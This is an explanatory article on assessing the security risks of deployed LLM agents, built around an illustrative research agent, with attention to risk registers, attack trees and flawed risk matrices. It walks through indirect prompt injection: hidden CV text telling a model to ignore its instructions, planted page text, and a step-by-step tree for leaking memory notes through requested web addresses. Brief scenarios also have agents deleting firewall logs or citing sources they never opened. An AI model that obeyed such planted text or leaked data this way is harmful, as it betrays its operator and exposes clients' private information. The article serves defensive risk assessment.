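# Security risk assessment of deployed LLM agents and what it can assure

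## What is a security risk assessment, and what does it assess when the system is an LLM agent?

A security risk assessment is a structured way to work out what could go wrong with a system, how likely each mishap or attack is, how much harm it would do, and which to deal with first. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as "identifying, estimating, and prioritizing information security risks". NIST wrote the guide for systems such as office networks, personnel databases and industrial controllers. Organisations now also have to assess LLM agents, systems in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a search engine, a code runner or a mail account. The organisation that deploys and runs an agent is its operator, which is often separate from both the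 developer that trained the model and the end user who types the requests.

### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) lists the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, along with the privileges that let the agent act. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote it with five agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

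For example, an operator might use a research agent to write background reports for its staff. The model comes from an outside developer, and the operator has written a page of standing instructions about tone, length and sources. The agent has three tools, which let it search the web, open a page and save a report. Its memory holds notes from earlier tasks, and its permissions let it write to a single shared folder.

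Suppose an employee asks the agent for a two-page report on heat pumps in old houses. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes in memory, and the employee's request. The model returns text requesting a web search, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model then returns text requesting the third result, and the software fetches that page and adds its text too. After perhaps a dozen such rounds, strangers have written most of the text in the prompt, and the model produces the report and a final request to save it. The model only produces text throughout, while the software turns some of that text into actions and handles all access to the web and the disk.

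### Indirect prompt injection

Anyone who can put text on a page that the agent opens can get that text into the model's input. In indirect prompt injection, sometimes called agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in such material. The attacker needs no account on the system.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs, and one candidate has added invisible text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. The research agent could meet the same problem on a page about heat pumps, where a line of white text on a white background asks AI systems to put the word "marmalade" in the title of their summary. Human visitors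 don't see the line. If the finished report has "marmalade" in its title, whoever wrote the page has decided part of what the agent did. A hidden request to recommend one brand of heat pump, or to send a file somewhere, would work the same way.

Web developers met a similar problem in SQL injection, where a visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fix this by making the database engine treat the visitor's input as data, whatever it contains. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates commands from data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour the operator's instructions or by labelling outside text, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever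 fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection. The research area is young and this forecast could turn out wrong, but operators have no complete fix today.

Attackers already use indirect prompt injection on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The research agent cannot make payments, so the worst it could do if it followed such text is write a strange report.

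### The vocabulary

Some everyday words have stricter meanings in security. A *threat* is a circumstance or event that could cause harm, in this case someone planting instructions on a page the agent opens. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that the threat can exploit. Here, the model may follow text from the page as if the operator had written it. NIST counts weaknesses in procedures and governance as well as in software, so having nobody responsible for reading the reports critically is also a vulnerability.

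*Impact* is the magnitude of the harm. *Likelihood* is the chance that the harm occurs within some period, such as the next year. For an attack, NIST bases likelihood on the chance that someone attempts it and the chance that the attempt does damage. The first estimate depends on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, which the operator of a research agent may know almost nothing about. The second can be at least partly tested.

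*Risk* combines likelihood and impact. *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes beneficial effects as well as the harmful ones that security work mostly deals with.

A *control*, or mitigation, is a measure that lowers the likelihood or impact of a risk. The operator might restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, or require a person to read each report before it goes to a client. ISO adds in a note to its definition that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". *Inherent risk* is the risk before any controls, and *residual risk* is what remains after them. The difference between the two estimates is the reduction in risk that the operator attributes to its controls. Inherent risk is slightly artificial,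 since hardly anyone runs a system with no protection. NIST's December 2025 report on integrating cybersecurity and enterprise risk management mostly uses the term current risk instead, meaning risk that management has already partly addressed.

NIST's glossary defines *assurance* as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. When an operator rates residual risk as "low", that rating is a claim, and assurance is the reason other people have to believe it.

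### The risk management cycle

ISO 31000 and NIST's 2012 guide both arrange the work as a cycle. ISO's steps are establishing the context, identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, and monitoring. NIST's guide has four broader stages (frame, assess, respond, monitor) and divides the assessment stage into preparing for the assessment, conducting it, communicating the results and maintaining it. NIST's 2025 report uses six steps close to ISO's, adapted from ISO 31000 and other models.

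For the research agent the cycle would go roughly like this:

1. Establish the context. The operator writes down what the agent is for, who relies on its reports, which laws apply, and how much risk management will tolerate.
2. Identify the risks. A planted page could slant a report, draw out something from the agent's memory, or send the agent into an endless loop of searches that runs up a bill.
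3. Analyse them, by estimating a likelihood and an impact for each.
4. Evaluate them, by ranking the estimates and comparing them with the tolerance from step 1.
5. Treat them. The operator can add controls, drop the feature that causes the trouble, share the loss with someone else (an insurer, for instance), or accept the risk as it stands.
6. Monitor. The operator watches logs, incidents and changes to the system, and goes round again.

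A risk register, a table with one row per risk, holds the results.

Neither document is a test that a system can pass. ISO states that organisations cannot use ISO 31000 for certification. NIST leaves the formality, rigour and level of detail of an assessment to each organisation, and cautions that assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement". Both texts predate LLM agents, and the third edition of ISO 31000 is still a committee draft. Their age alone doesn't rule out using them for agents, since the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners recommend fitting the risks of agents into an organisation's existing security model. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

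### The deployment is the thing to assess

Faced with an agent, the obvious thing to ask is whether the model is secure. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that this is the wrong unit, and describe a deployment by six parts:

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

M is the model or models, C is the pipeline that builds the prompt, D is the data sources the system can reach, T is the tools and external interfaces, A is the authority the operator delegates to the system, and H is human oversight and incident response. Tools and authority are easy to confuse. For example, the ability to send e-mail is a tool, but whose mailbox the system uses is a matter of authority, and whether someone has to approve the message is a matter of oversight.

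Suppose the operator of the research agent uses the same model for a second purpose, as an office assistant.

| Part | Research agent | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model X | Model X |
| Context pipeline | Instructions, request, web pages | The same, plus incoming e-mail and internal documents |
| Data | Public web, notes from earlier tasks | Public web, client files, an employee's mailbox |
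| Tools | Search, open a page, save a report | The same, plus send e-mail |
| Authority | Write to one folder | Act in the employee's name |
| Human oversight | An employee reads each report before using it | Nobody checks individual messages |

If both agents read the same poisoned web page, the research agent may produce a slanted report, which the employee may or may not catch. The office assistant may search the client files and email what it finds to the attacker. This harm is far greater, even if the model is equally easy to manipulate in both settings. David C estimates the potential harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be.

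Hashemi Natanzi and Tang rank common deployments similarly. They give a public chatbot without tools medium priority and an agent with e-mail, calendar and browser high priority. They consider risks most urgent where untrusted content, private data and external actions come together. The office assistant has all three. The research agent mainly handles untrusted content, but it can also leak private data through browsing. Whoever runs a site sees the addresses the agent requests from it, so a planted instruction could make the agent put a private note from its memory into an address and request it. An operator who assumes that browsing only reads data would miss this risk.

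The model still matters, because one that better resists injected text lowers the likelihood in both columns. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang claim that tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size does, but they argue this without a measured comparison. Either way, a developer's security tests of its model cover one of the six parts, and perhaps a little of a second, so an operator can't use them as an assessment of its own deployment.

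### Where agents strain the older methods

NIST's guide traces most vulnerabilities in information systems to controls that someone failed to apply or applied with weaknesses. On that view, an assessment naturally ends in a list of repairs. But an LLM agent reads instructions and data through the same channel, and its operator cannot repair that. According to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, natural language in these systems serves at once as data, instruction, policy, evidence and plan, and delimiters or warnings in the prompt do not make a hard boundary between them. The operator can still limit what the model's output sets in motion, through permissions, approved destinations and other checks outside the model. These checks lower the risk of injection, often by a lot, but do not eliminate it.

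An LLM agent's behaviour also varies from run to run. A single check is strong evidence of whether a conventional access rule blocks a given request. But the research agent might ignore the marmalade line in one run and follow it in the next, given the same page and the same request, so one clean run is weak evidence. An assessor needs to measure how often attacks succeed over many attempts, and to consider how good those attempts were.

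Finally, changing the model or a tool gives the operator a different system. This problem is partly an old one. NIST wrote in 2012 that the validity of any risk assessment is "bounded in time", because systems and threats change. But while the operator of a conventional system usually makes or at least installs the changes, the operator of an agent may not even hear of them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that developers of many leading models release new versions silently, and that an update to the model or the prompt can alter behaviour while the application code stays the same. An assessment of the research agent could therefore go out of date overnight without the operator changing anything. New tools are more visible, but their effect is easy to underrate. One line in a configuration file may be enough to let the research agent send e-mail, which would bring it much closer to the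 right-hand column of the table.

### Two uses of an assessment

NIST lists several decisions that an assessment can support, including which controls to select and whether to authorise a system to operate. The operator uses the assessment to decide what to fix when it selects controls, but when it seeks authorisation, it presents the assessment to a board, client or regulator as evidence that the deployment is safe enough to run.

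A risk assessment can be useful as a guide even if it is incomplete. If the operator of the research agent lists eight risks but misses a ninth, and the list leads them to restrict which sites the agent can open, the exercise was probably worthwhile. The same document is much weaker as evidence that the agent is safe, because the ninth risk may be the one that makes that claim false. Readers who took no part in the assessment can't easily tell a thorough list from a hasty one, and they know that the operator wants to go ahead.

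It also matters exactly what the operator claims. According to NIST's glossary, assurance typically applies to specific claims and comes from methods that generate credible evidence for them. "The research agent is safe" is too vague for anyone to support or refute. A tester could try to disprove a more specific claim, such as "No text on a web page can make the research agent write outside its reports folder", and an engineer might even be able to prove it.

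## How are an agent's risks found and entered in a register?

To build a risk register, an operator inventories the agent, diagrams how data moves through it, lists the threats, and records each one as a specific failure. The operator then scores each failure, chooses controls, rescores it with the controls in place, and sets a review date. No single step is very hard, but the early ones deserve the most care, because if the operator leaves a data flow out of the diagram, its risks will usually be missing from the register too.

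### Inventory and data flows

The six parts that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use to describe a deployment work well as headings for the inventory. Under each heading, the operator should record details such as the exact model version and the account that the software uses to save reports. The research agent needs to write to only one folder, but if an administrator reused an existing account, the software may be able to write to the whole drive.

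The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian edition of the guidance that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote with its partners, describes this as a common mistake. Its examples are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking, and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox.

The assessor next draws a diagram with a box for each part and an arrow for each movement of data, then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between zones with different levels of privilege. In the research agent, text crosses a boundary on the way in when the software fetches a page, and on the way out when it requests an address, because the site's owner sees that address. Computer Weekly's *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI prepare for post quantum era* reports that a 2025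 draft on agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency gives similar advice, explaining how to assess risks by mapping workflows and finding the points that attackers could exploit.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, drew eight trust boundaries around a model of a healthcare system. They treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure. This keeps the work manageable, but the assumption can fail when an agent has a memory. Suppose the research agent copies a planted sentence from a web page into its notes in March and reads those notes in June. The June flow comes from the agent's own memory, and on most diagrams it crosses no boundary. The assessor can fix this by drawing memory as a separate zone and trusting it no more than the least trustworthy page the agent has copied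 from.

### Where the threats come from

Once the diagram is finished, the assessor can ask what an attacker could do at each arrow. Nagaraja and Bahsi did this with STRIDE, a much older checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Public catalogues help assessors find threats they wouldn't think of alone.

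OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its current list for anything built on an LLM is in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the order is:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
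3. Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search layer behind an AI system's documents and memory)
10. Improper output handling

Several of these quickly become rows in the research agent's register. Unbounded consumption covers the endless loop of searches that runs up a bill, and hidden context exposure covers leaks of the page of standing instructions. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders could find those instructions, so the operator should keep passwords out of them.

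Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had also drawn on thousands of real incidents for this one. According to figures from its co-founder Steve Wilson, reported by the software security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort.

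Prompt injection ranks first because of the votes. By incident count alone, it would not have made the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, or if people filed incidents under the data that leaked instead of the injected text that caused the leak. The counts alone don't show which explanation is correct. Misinformation is among the top risks by incidents but ranks seventh, while votes and incidents match closely for sensitive information disclosure. The operator of the research agent should therefore read prompt injection's first place as expert opinion about danger, not as evidence that it is the most frequent problem.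 For an agent whose whole job is writing factual reports, misinformation probably belongs well above seventh.

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). It covers risks that arise because a system acts autonomously. Its first entry is agent goal hijack, which includes indirect prompt injection.

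Two other catalogues arrange threats differently. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage) and techniques (how they do it). This helps the assessor work out the order of events in an attack. MAESTRO divides an agentic system into seven architectural layers, which prompts the assessor to check layers that nobody has thought about. The catalogues overlap a lot. The dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* maps incidents to both OWASP lists and to ATLAS, with MAESTRO's layers as a companion. An assessor who uses all four should therefore expect to find the same threat several times and will need to merge rows.

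The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort risks into five categories, and describe a fictional incident for each.

| Category | The agencies' scenario | A version for the research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments | The account for saving reports can overwrite any file on the drive |
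| Design and configuration | A customer support agent relies on old authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components | The software checks the first address against the approved list but not the redirect that follows |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them | The agent cites sources that it never opened, because its instructions ask for ten |
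| Structural | Connected agents keep replanning, overload the system, and accept each other's invented outputs as true | A second agent, added to check reports, repeats the first one's errors as facts |
| Accountability | Several agents process a payment wrongly, and nobody can work out which decision caused the error | The logs keep the report but not the pages behind it, so nobody can find the page that slanted it |

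Several of these failures need no attacker, so catalogues of attacks tend to leave them out. The agencies also want operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For example, the research agent's operator can delete a bad report but can't take back a private note that the agent has already sent out in a web address.

The agencies recommend threat modelling with the OWASP and ATLAS catalogues, but they warn that OWASP's 2025 LLM list and ATLAS focus on weaknesses of LLMs, so some attacks unique to agents may be missing. They wrote this before the August 2026 edition. Much of the rest of their document lists recommended controls for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. For example, they advise operators to grant access and autonomy in stages, and to decide in advance which actions need human approval rather than let the agent decide. They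 say that until the field matures, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

### Attack trees

A risk described only as "prompt injection" can't be scored yet, because the description doesn't specify what the attacker gains. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that existing studies of LLM systems tend to leave threats too vague to estimate their likelihood or impact properly, and they propose using attack trees to fix this.

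Nagaraja and Bahsi examine a healthcare system in which users type questions into a web application. An LLM agent called the orchestrator passes material between the application, the language model, a store of health records, and outside services such as translation and clinical databases. They start from three goals an attacker might have: to interfere with medical procedures, to leak health records, or to disrupt access to the system. Each goal becomes the root of a tree. The steps that lead to it branch out below, joined by AND where the attacker needs all of them and by OR where any one is enough. The leaves are single actions.

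They also describe each threat in three phases. For indirect prompt injection, the *precondition* is that the system uses outside resources without sanitising what they return. In the *execution phase*, an attacker hides an instruction in a source that the system trusts. The *final impact* might be that the model recommends a drug the patient should not take. Describing threats this way shows that injection shares a precondition with knowledge-base poisoning, so one control may help against both.

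A tree for the research agent could look like this:

- Goal: a private note from the agent's memory reaches an outsider. The attacker needs all of the following.
  - The memory contains a private note.
  - The attacker's text gets into the prompt, by any one of these routes:
    - the agent opens a page that the attacker owns
    - the agent opens an honest site where the attacker has left a comment
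    - the agent rereads a note that an earlier page poisoned
  - The model follows the text.
  - The note gets out, by either of these routes:
    - the agent requests a web address that contains the note
    - the agent puts the note into a report that goes to a client

A list of approved sites would block the first of the three routes into the prompt but leave the other two, which are old notes and comments on approved sites. Keeping private notes out of memory would block every path in the tree, because every path needs those notes to be there. This difference is hard to see in a flat list of threats.

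Nagaraja and Bahsi then score each risk by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. An impact of 5 means life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system. Likelihood depends on how much the attacker must know about the organisation's procedures and on the attack's technical difficulty. They label paths as direct, indirect (working through a side effect) or situational (possible only in rare conditions), and consider direct paths generally more feasible. When several paths lead to the same risk, they score only the most plausible one.

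That rule stops a far-fetched chain of events from driving the score, but it understates a risk with many workable paths. If a goal has *n* independent paths, and path *i* succeeds within a year with probability *p*ᵢ, then

P(goal) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

With three paths of 30% each, this comes to about 66%, while the most plausible path alone gives 30%. Real paths are seldom independent. Every path for the research agent depends on the model following planted text, so the true figure would probably be between the two. The rule can also hide the value of a control. If the operator closes one of three equally plausible paths, the attacker has fewer options but the score doesn't change.

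### A row in the ARC framework

Drawing trees for every agent takes time and some training in security. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue that in-depth, customised assessments of every agentic system are unsustainable, and that threat modelling with frameworks such as MAESTRO is too complex for many developers. Their Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework gives developers a ready-made register to adapt. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and Singapore's national framework for agentic AI refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

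Every risk in an ARC register joins an element, a failure mode and a hazard. The elements come in three groups:

- components of an agent: the LLM, its instructions, its tools and its memory
- the design of the system: how agents connect, who may do what, and what gets logged
- capabilities: what the system can do on its own, such as search the internet, run code or make payments

The website of GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that apply only to agents with a given capability. Khoo and colleagues analyse capabilities rather than tools because many tools do the same thing, and a single connection to a code-hosting site can do a dozen things. Controls for each tool would also soon be out of date.

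Khoo and colleagues identify risks by combining an element of the agent with a failure mode and a hazard. The 20 elements are 4 components, 3 aspects of design and 13 capabilities. In the three failure modes, the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The hazards fall into nine categories, four for security (such as data breaches) and five for safety (such as misrepresentation). This gives 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 combinations, but they acknowledge that many make no sense, and their draft register has 46 risks. They suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support.

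Their main worked example is an imaginary agent called Researcher, which is nearly the same as the research agent here. It clarifies a question, plans the research, searches the web and compiles a report. The middle column below shows its row for injection through websites. The right-hand column shows a narrower row that the research agent's operator might write if some notes in the agent's memory concerned a client's confidential plans.

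| Field | Researcher (Khoo and colleagues) | Research agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Malicious websites open the agent to prompt injection | Text on a page makes the agent request an address containing a client's private plans, and the owner of the page reads them |
| Element | Internet and search access | Internet and search access, together with memory |
| Failure mode | External manipulation | External manipulation |
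| Hazard | All security and safety categories | Data breach |
| Impact | 4: harm can spread beyond the system and hurt the company's reputation | 5: the client may sue, and others may leave |
| Likelihood | 5: real cases exist, and the attacker needs no access to the system | 3: the attack works only if a private note is in memory when the agent meets the page |
| Controls | Guardrails that detect injection; filtering of web content before it enters the prompt; structured search interfaces in place of scraping | No client material in memory; the software opens only addresses that the search engine returned |
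| Residual impact and likelihood | Not given | 2 and 2 |
| Owner | Not given | The head of research, by name |
| Review date | Not given | In three months, or at any change of model or tool |

The row for Researcher works as an entry in a shared catalogue, but it is too broad for an operator's own register. It covers both the word "marmalade" appearing in a title and the loss of a client's secrets, and a single impact score of 4 can't describe both. A tester would also have trouble knowing when the failure had happened. The narrower row gives the cause, the event and the harm, so a tester can set up a page and check whether the agent requests the address. But if an operator writes a separate row for every possible result of injection, nobody will read the register.

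### From 38 risks to 10

Khoo and colleagues count 38 risks that apply to Researcher, based on its three capabilities (planning, natural language communication, and internet and search access). The imaginary company then scores each risk for impact and likelihood, and keeps the ten that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. These ten risks have 17 associated controls, which the team has to adopt or adapt.

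Their second example, Vibe Coder, lets people without technical skills build simple web apps by describing them. It can also choose among tools, run code, manage files and configure systems, so more risks apply to it, 48 in all. Its company is more cautious and sets both thresholds at 3, which leaves 25 relevant risks. One is that the agent overwrites or deletes database tables. Khoo and colleagues rate this risk's impact at 3, because Vibe Coder deploys apps only for testing, and its likelihood at 4, because other coding agents have failed this way.

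Khoo and colleagues mention both the thresholds and the agents as causes of the gap between 10 and 25, but they don't say how much of it comes from each. An operator comparing two of its own agents should use the same thresholds for both.

The figures for Researcher are also hard to retrace. The appendix assesses 28 rows, not 38, and marks nine as relevant. Only three of those nine are among the ten risks that the main text names. The printed register lists one of the ten as injection through computer use, a capability that Researcher doesn't have. Vibe Coder is said to have 48 risks, but the printed register contains only 46. The most likely explanation is that the text and the appendices draw on different versions of the register. The example still shows how the method works, but readers can't use it to check whether the method kept the right ten risks. Khoo and colleagues note that ARC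 has not yet been evaluated empirically.

A more serious problem with the filter is that a risk must pass both thresholds to stay. Researcher's company would therefore drop a risk with impact 5 and likelihood 3 but keep one with impact 3 and likelihood 4. Multiplying the scores, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do, would rank the dropped risk higher, at 15 against 12. No row in the Researcher appendix has an impact of 5, so the problem doesn't show up there, but one row does have impact 3 and likelihood 4. It covers controversial or sensitive content, such as denigrating comments about competitors, and the filter keeps it.

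The leak of the client's plans would be dropped, even though the broad row on injection, which includes that leak, passes easily with scores of 4 and 5. By describing the failure more exactly, the operator would have removed its worst version from the list of risks that need a control.

One reason to filter by likelihood is that a small team can't give real attention to 38 risks. Khoo and colleagues also let each organisation set the thresholds to suit its appetite for risk. Vibe Coder's lower thresholds would keep the leak but still drop a risk with impact 5 and likelihood 2, so lowering the thresholds only changes which high-impact risks are dropped. A simple fix is to keep every risk with impact 5, whatever its likelihood. The operator would have a few more rows to manage, but would depend a little less on likelihood estimates that may be little better than guesses.

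Some of the low likelihoods in the appendix also assume that controls are already in place, which makes them closer to residual scores than to inherent ones. The risk of a compromised LLM gets a likelihood of 1 because Researcher uses verified models from trusted providers. Untrusted text in the system instructions gets a 1 because delimiters separate the user's text from the system's, although Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that delimiters make no hard boundary. Once the filter drops such a row, the register no longer requires the control that kept its score low. Someone who later swaps in a cheaper model from an unknown provider will find no active row recording that the old choice of provider was a safety measure. The operator can avoid this by scoring without the control first, or at least by keeping dropped rows with the reasons for dropping them.

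### Controls and the second score

Khoo and colleagues grade controls by how binding they are. Level 0 controls are fundamental, and organisations must adopt them as they stand. Organisations can adapt Level 1 controls, and Level 2 controls are best practice for high-risk systems. Of the three controls for injection through websites, the guardrails and the structured search interfaces are Level 0 and the filtering is Level 1.

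The register should record whether each control lowers the impact or the likelihood, and why. For the research agent, keeping client material out of memory mainly lowers the impact, since the attacker has less to steal. Restricting the agent to addresses from the search engine lowers the likelihood, because planted text can no longer lead it to an invented address with a note inside. Neither control depends on the model recognising an attack. A guardrail that checks for injected text also lowers the likelihood, but the operator can't know by how much without testing. A structured search interface may remove a page's invisible formatting, but it still returns text written by strangers.

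The residual scores in the illustrative row, 2 for impact and 2 for likelihood, need the same kind of justification. Impact is 2 rather than 1 because the employee's own request could still leak if it mentions the client. Likelihood is also 2 because somebody may put client material back into memory when the reports get worse without it.

ARC's worked example ends with the list of 17 controls and does not score the risks again. But Khoo and colleagues say that evaluating residual risk is crucial, and that no one can credibly claim that a list of technical controls neutralises every threat. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the organisation needs further measures, technical or otherwise. Khoo and colleagues also tell organisations to review the register at regular intervals. The affected rows need an earlier review after a new model version, a new tool or an incident.

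### What the lists leave out

Khoo and colleagues name two common sources of residual risk. One is weakness in the controls, for example when a guardrail trained on past attacks fails against a new one. The other is the interaction of two or more capabilities. For example, the research agent could reveal much more with both memory and web access than with either alone. A register that starts from single elements has no obvious place to record such interactions. Thirteen capabilities already make 78 pairs, not counting memory or larger groups, which is too many to give each its own row.

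The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call component-level analysis "insufficient" for agents, and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec. An analyst using STPA starts with the losses that the organisation can't accept, then asks when a normal action would lead to one. For example, the research agent normally opens web pages, but doing so becomes dangerous once a private note is in the prompt. This suggests cutting off web access as soon as private material enters the prompt, a control that an analyst working from a list of components might never find.

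The suggestion to keep only risks with support from research or real cases protects a register from far-fetched entries, but it also excludes anything that has not happened yet, including new attacks. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) partly automates the search for such support. The system, from IBM Research, takes a description of a use and a category from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large taxonomy of AI risks, and combines them into a claim of the form "r is a risk in u". It splits the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for documents that support or contradict each, and accepts the risk if more than half of the smaller claims find support. It then produces a risk card listing the relevant risks with the sources for each, so a reviewer can trace an entry to its evidence.

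Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, in which the risk had already caused an incident, and on 120 cases without the risk, written by ChatGPT. LITMUS achieved an F1 score of 0.91, which reflects both how many of the real risks it found and how many of its findings were correct. An open-weight model working alone, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.92 but often cited sources that don't exist. When the researchers reworded the claims to deny the risk, the model's score fell to 0.87. LITMUS stayed at 0.91, even though it missed 23 of the 200 real risks, up from 4 with the original wording. Its main advantage over a model alone is therefore that it provides evidence people can check.

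The researchers gave LITMUS an anonymous description of a house-price forecasting system, based on the American property company Zillow, which had closed a division after inaccurate predictions. LITMUS found papers about highly accurate price models and wrongly rejected the risk. It also gives the same verdict when it finds no evidence as when it finds evidence against a risk. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that a risk which has never occurred and doesn't appear in the literature may be the most important one to flag. All 200 real risks in their test came from recorded incidents, so the test can't show how LITMUS performs on new ones. An operator can reasonably use risk cards to support a row, but shouldn't delete a row because no card supports it.

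An operator also can't register the risks of an agent it doesn't know about. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it. This should work well for agents that use their own credentials. But if an employee gives a personal agent the password to a work mailbox, the agent's activity appears on the mail server as the employee's. Some agents can also create sub-agents for parts of a task, so an operator may register a research agent correctly and still lack entries for the sub-agents it creates.

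## Do the likelihood and impact scores measure anything?

A score from 1 to 5 is only a rank, so multiplying likelihood by impact can't measure how much risk the controls removed. In the research agent's register, the leak of a client's plans has an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 before controls, and 2 for each afterwards. The product falls from 15 to 4, but this doesn't establish that the controls removed almost three quarters of the risk.

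### Ranks and quantities

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses a standard classification of scales to explain the problem. An *ordinal* scale, such as school grades, only puts things in order. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature, differences are also meaningful, and on a *ratio* scale, such as weight or probability, ratios are too. A 10% chance is therefore twice a 5% chance, but likelihood scores are ordinal, so a 4 does not mean twice as likely as a 2. The operator could just as well have labelled those bands D and B, so multiplying the scores is not meaningful.

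Suppose the operator's likelihood band 2 covers 1–10% a year and band 3 covers 10–50%. Impact band 3 covers $100,000 to $1 million, and band 4 covers $1 million to $10 million. Two risks might then look like this:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of client plans | 9% (band 2) | $9 million (band 4) | 8 | $810,000 |
| Runaway search bill | 11% (band 3) | $110,000 (band 3) | 9 | $12,100 |

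The search bill ranks higher, even though the leak has about 67 times the expected loss.

Both risks are close to the edges of their bands, which makes the gap unusually large. Expected losses range from $10,000 to $1 million in the leak's cell and from $10,000 to $500,000 in the search bill's. But even at the geometric midpoint of each band, the expected loss is about $100,000 for the leak's cell and about $71,000 for the search bill's, so the scores still put them in the wrong order.

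The ranking also depends on how the operator numbers the bands. If it numbered the impact bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, they would stay in the same order, but the leak would score 16 and the search bill 12.

Adding ranks is easier to defend than multiplying them if every band spans the same factor, such as ten, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. The leak and the search bill would then tie at 6, which is less misleading. Krisper finds a different weakness in ISO 26262, a car industry standard that adds ranks from roughly logarithmic scales. One band covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" and the next covers "once a month or more often", so it is unclear where something that happens six times a year belongs. Moving a borderline case down a band can halve the development effort the standard requires, which gives engineers a reason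 to prefer the lower band.

### When a risk matrix gets the order wrong

Many organisations skip the arithmetic and use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side, impact along the other, and a colour in each cell. The best-known critique is Louis Anthony Cox's paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, goes through the paper's main proofs.

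Cox defines risk as likelihood times impact and shows that a matrix's colours often disagree with that product. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Many pairs get the same colour, and in others the smaller risk gets the worse rating. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's from a US military standard, in which one tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. The small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, but they get a medium rating while the weekly leak gets a high one.

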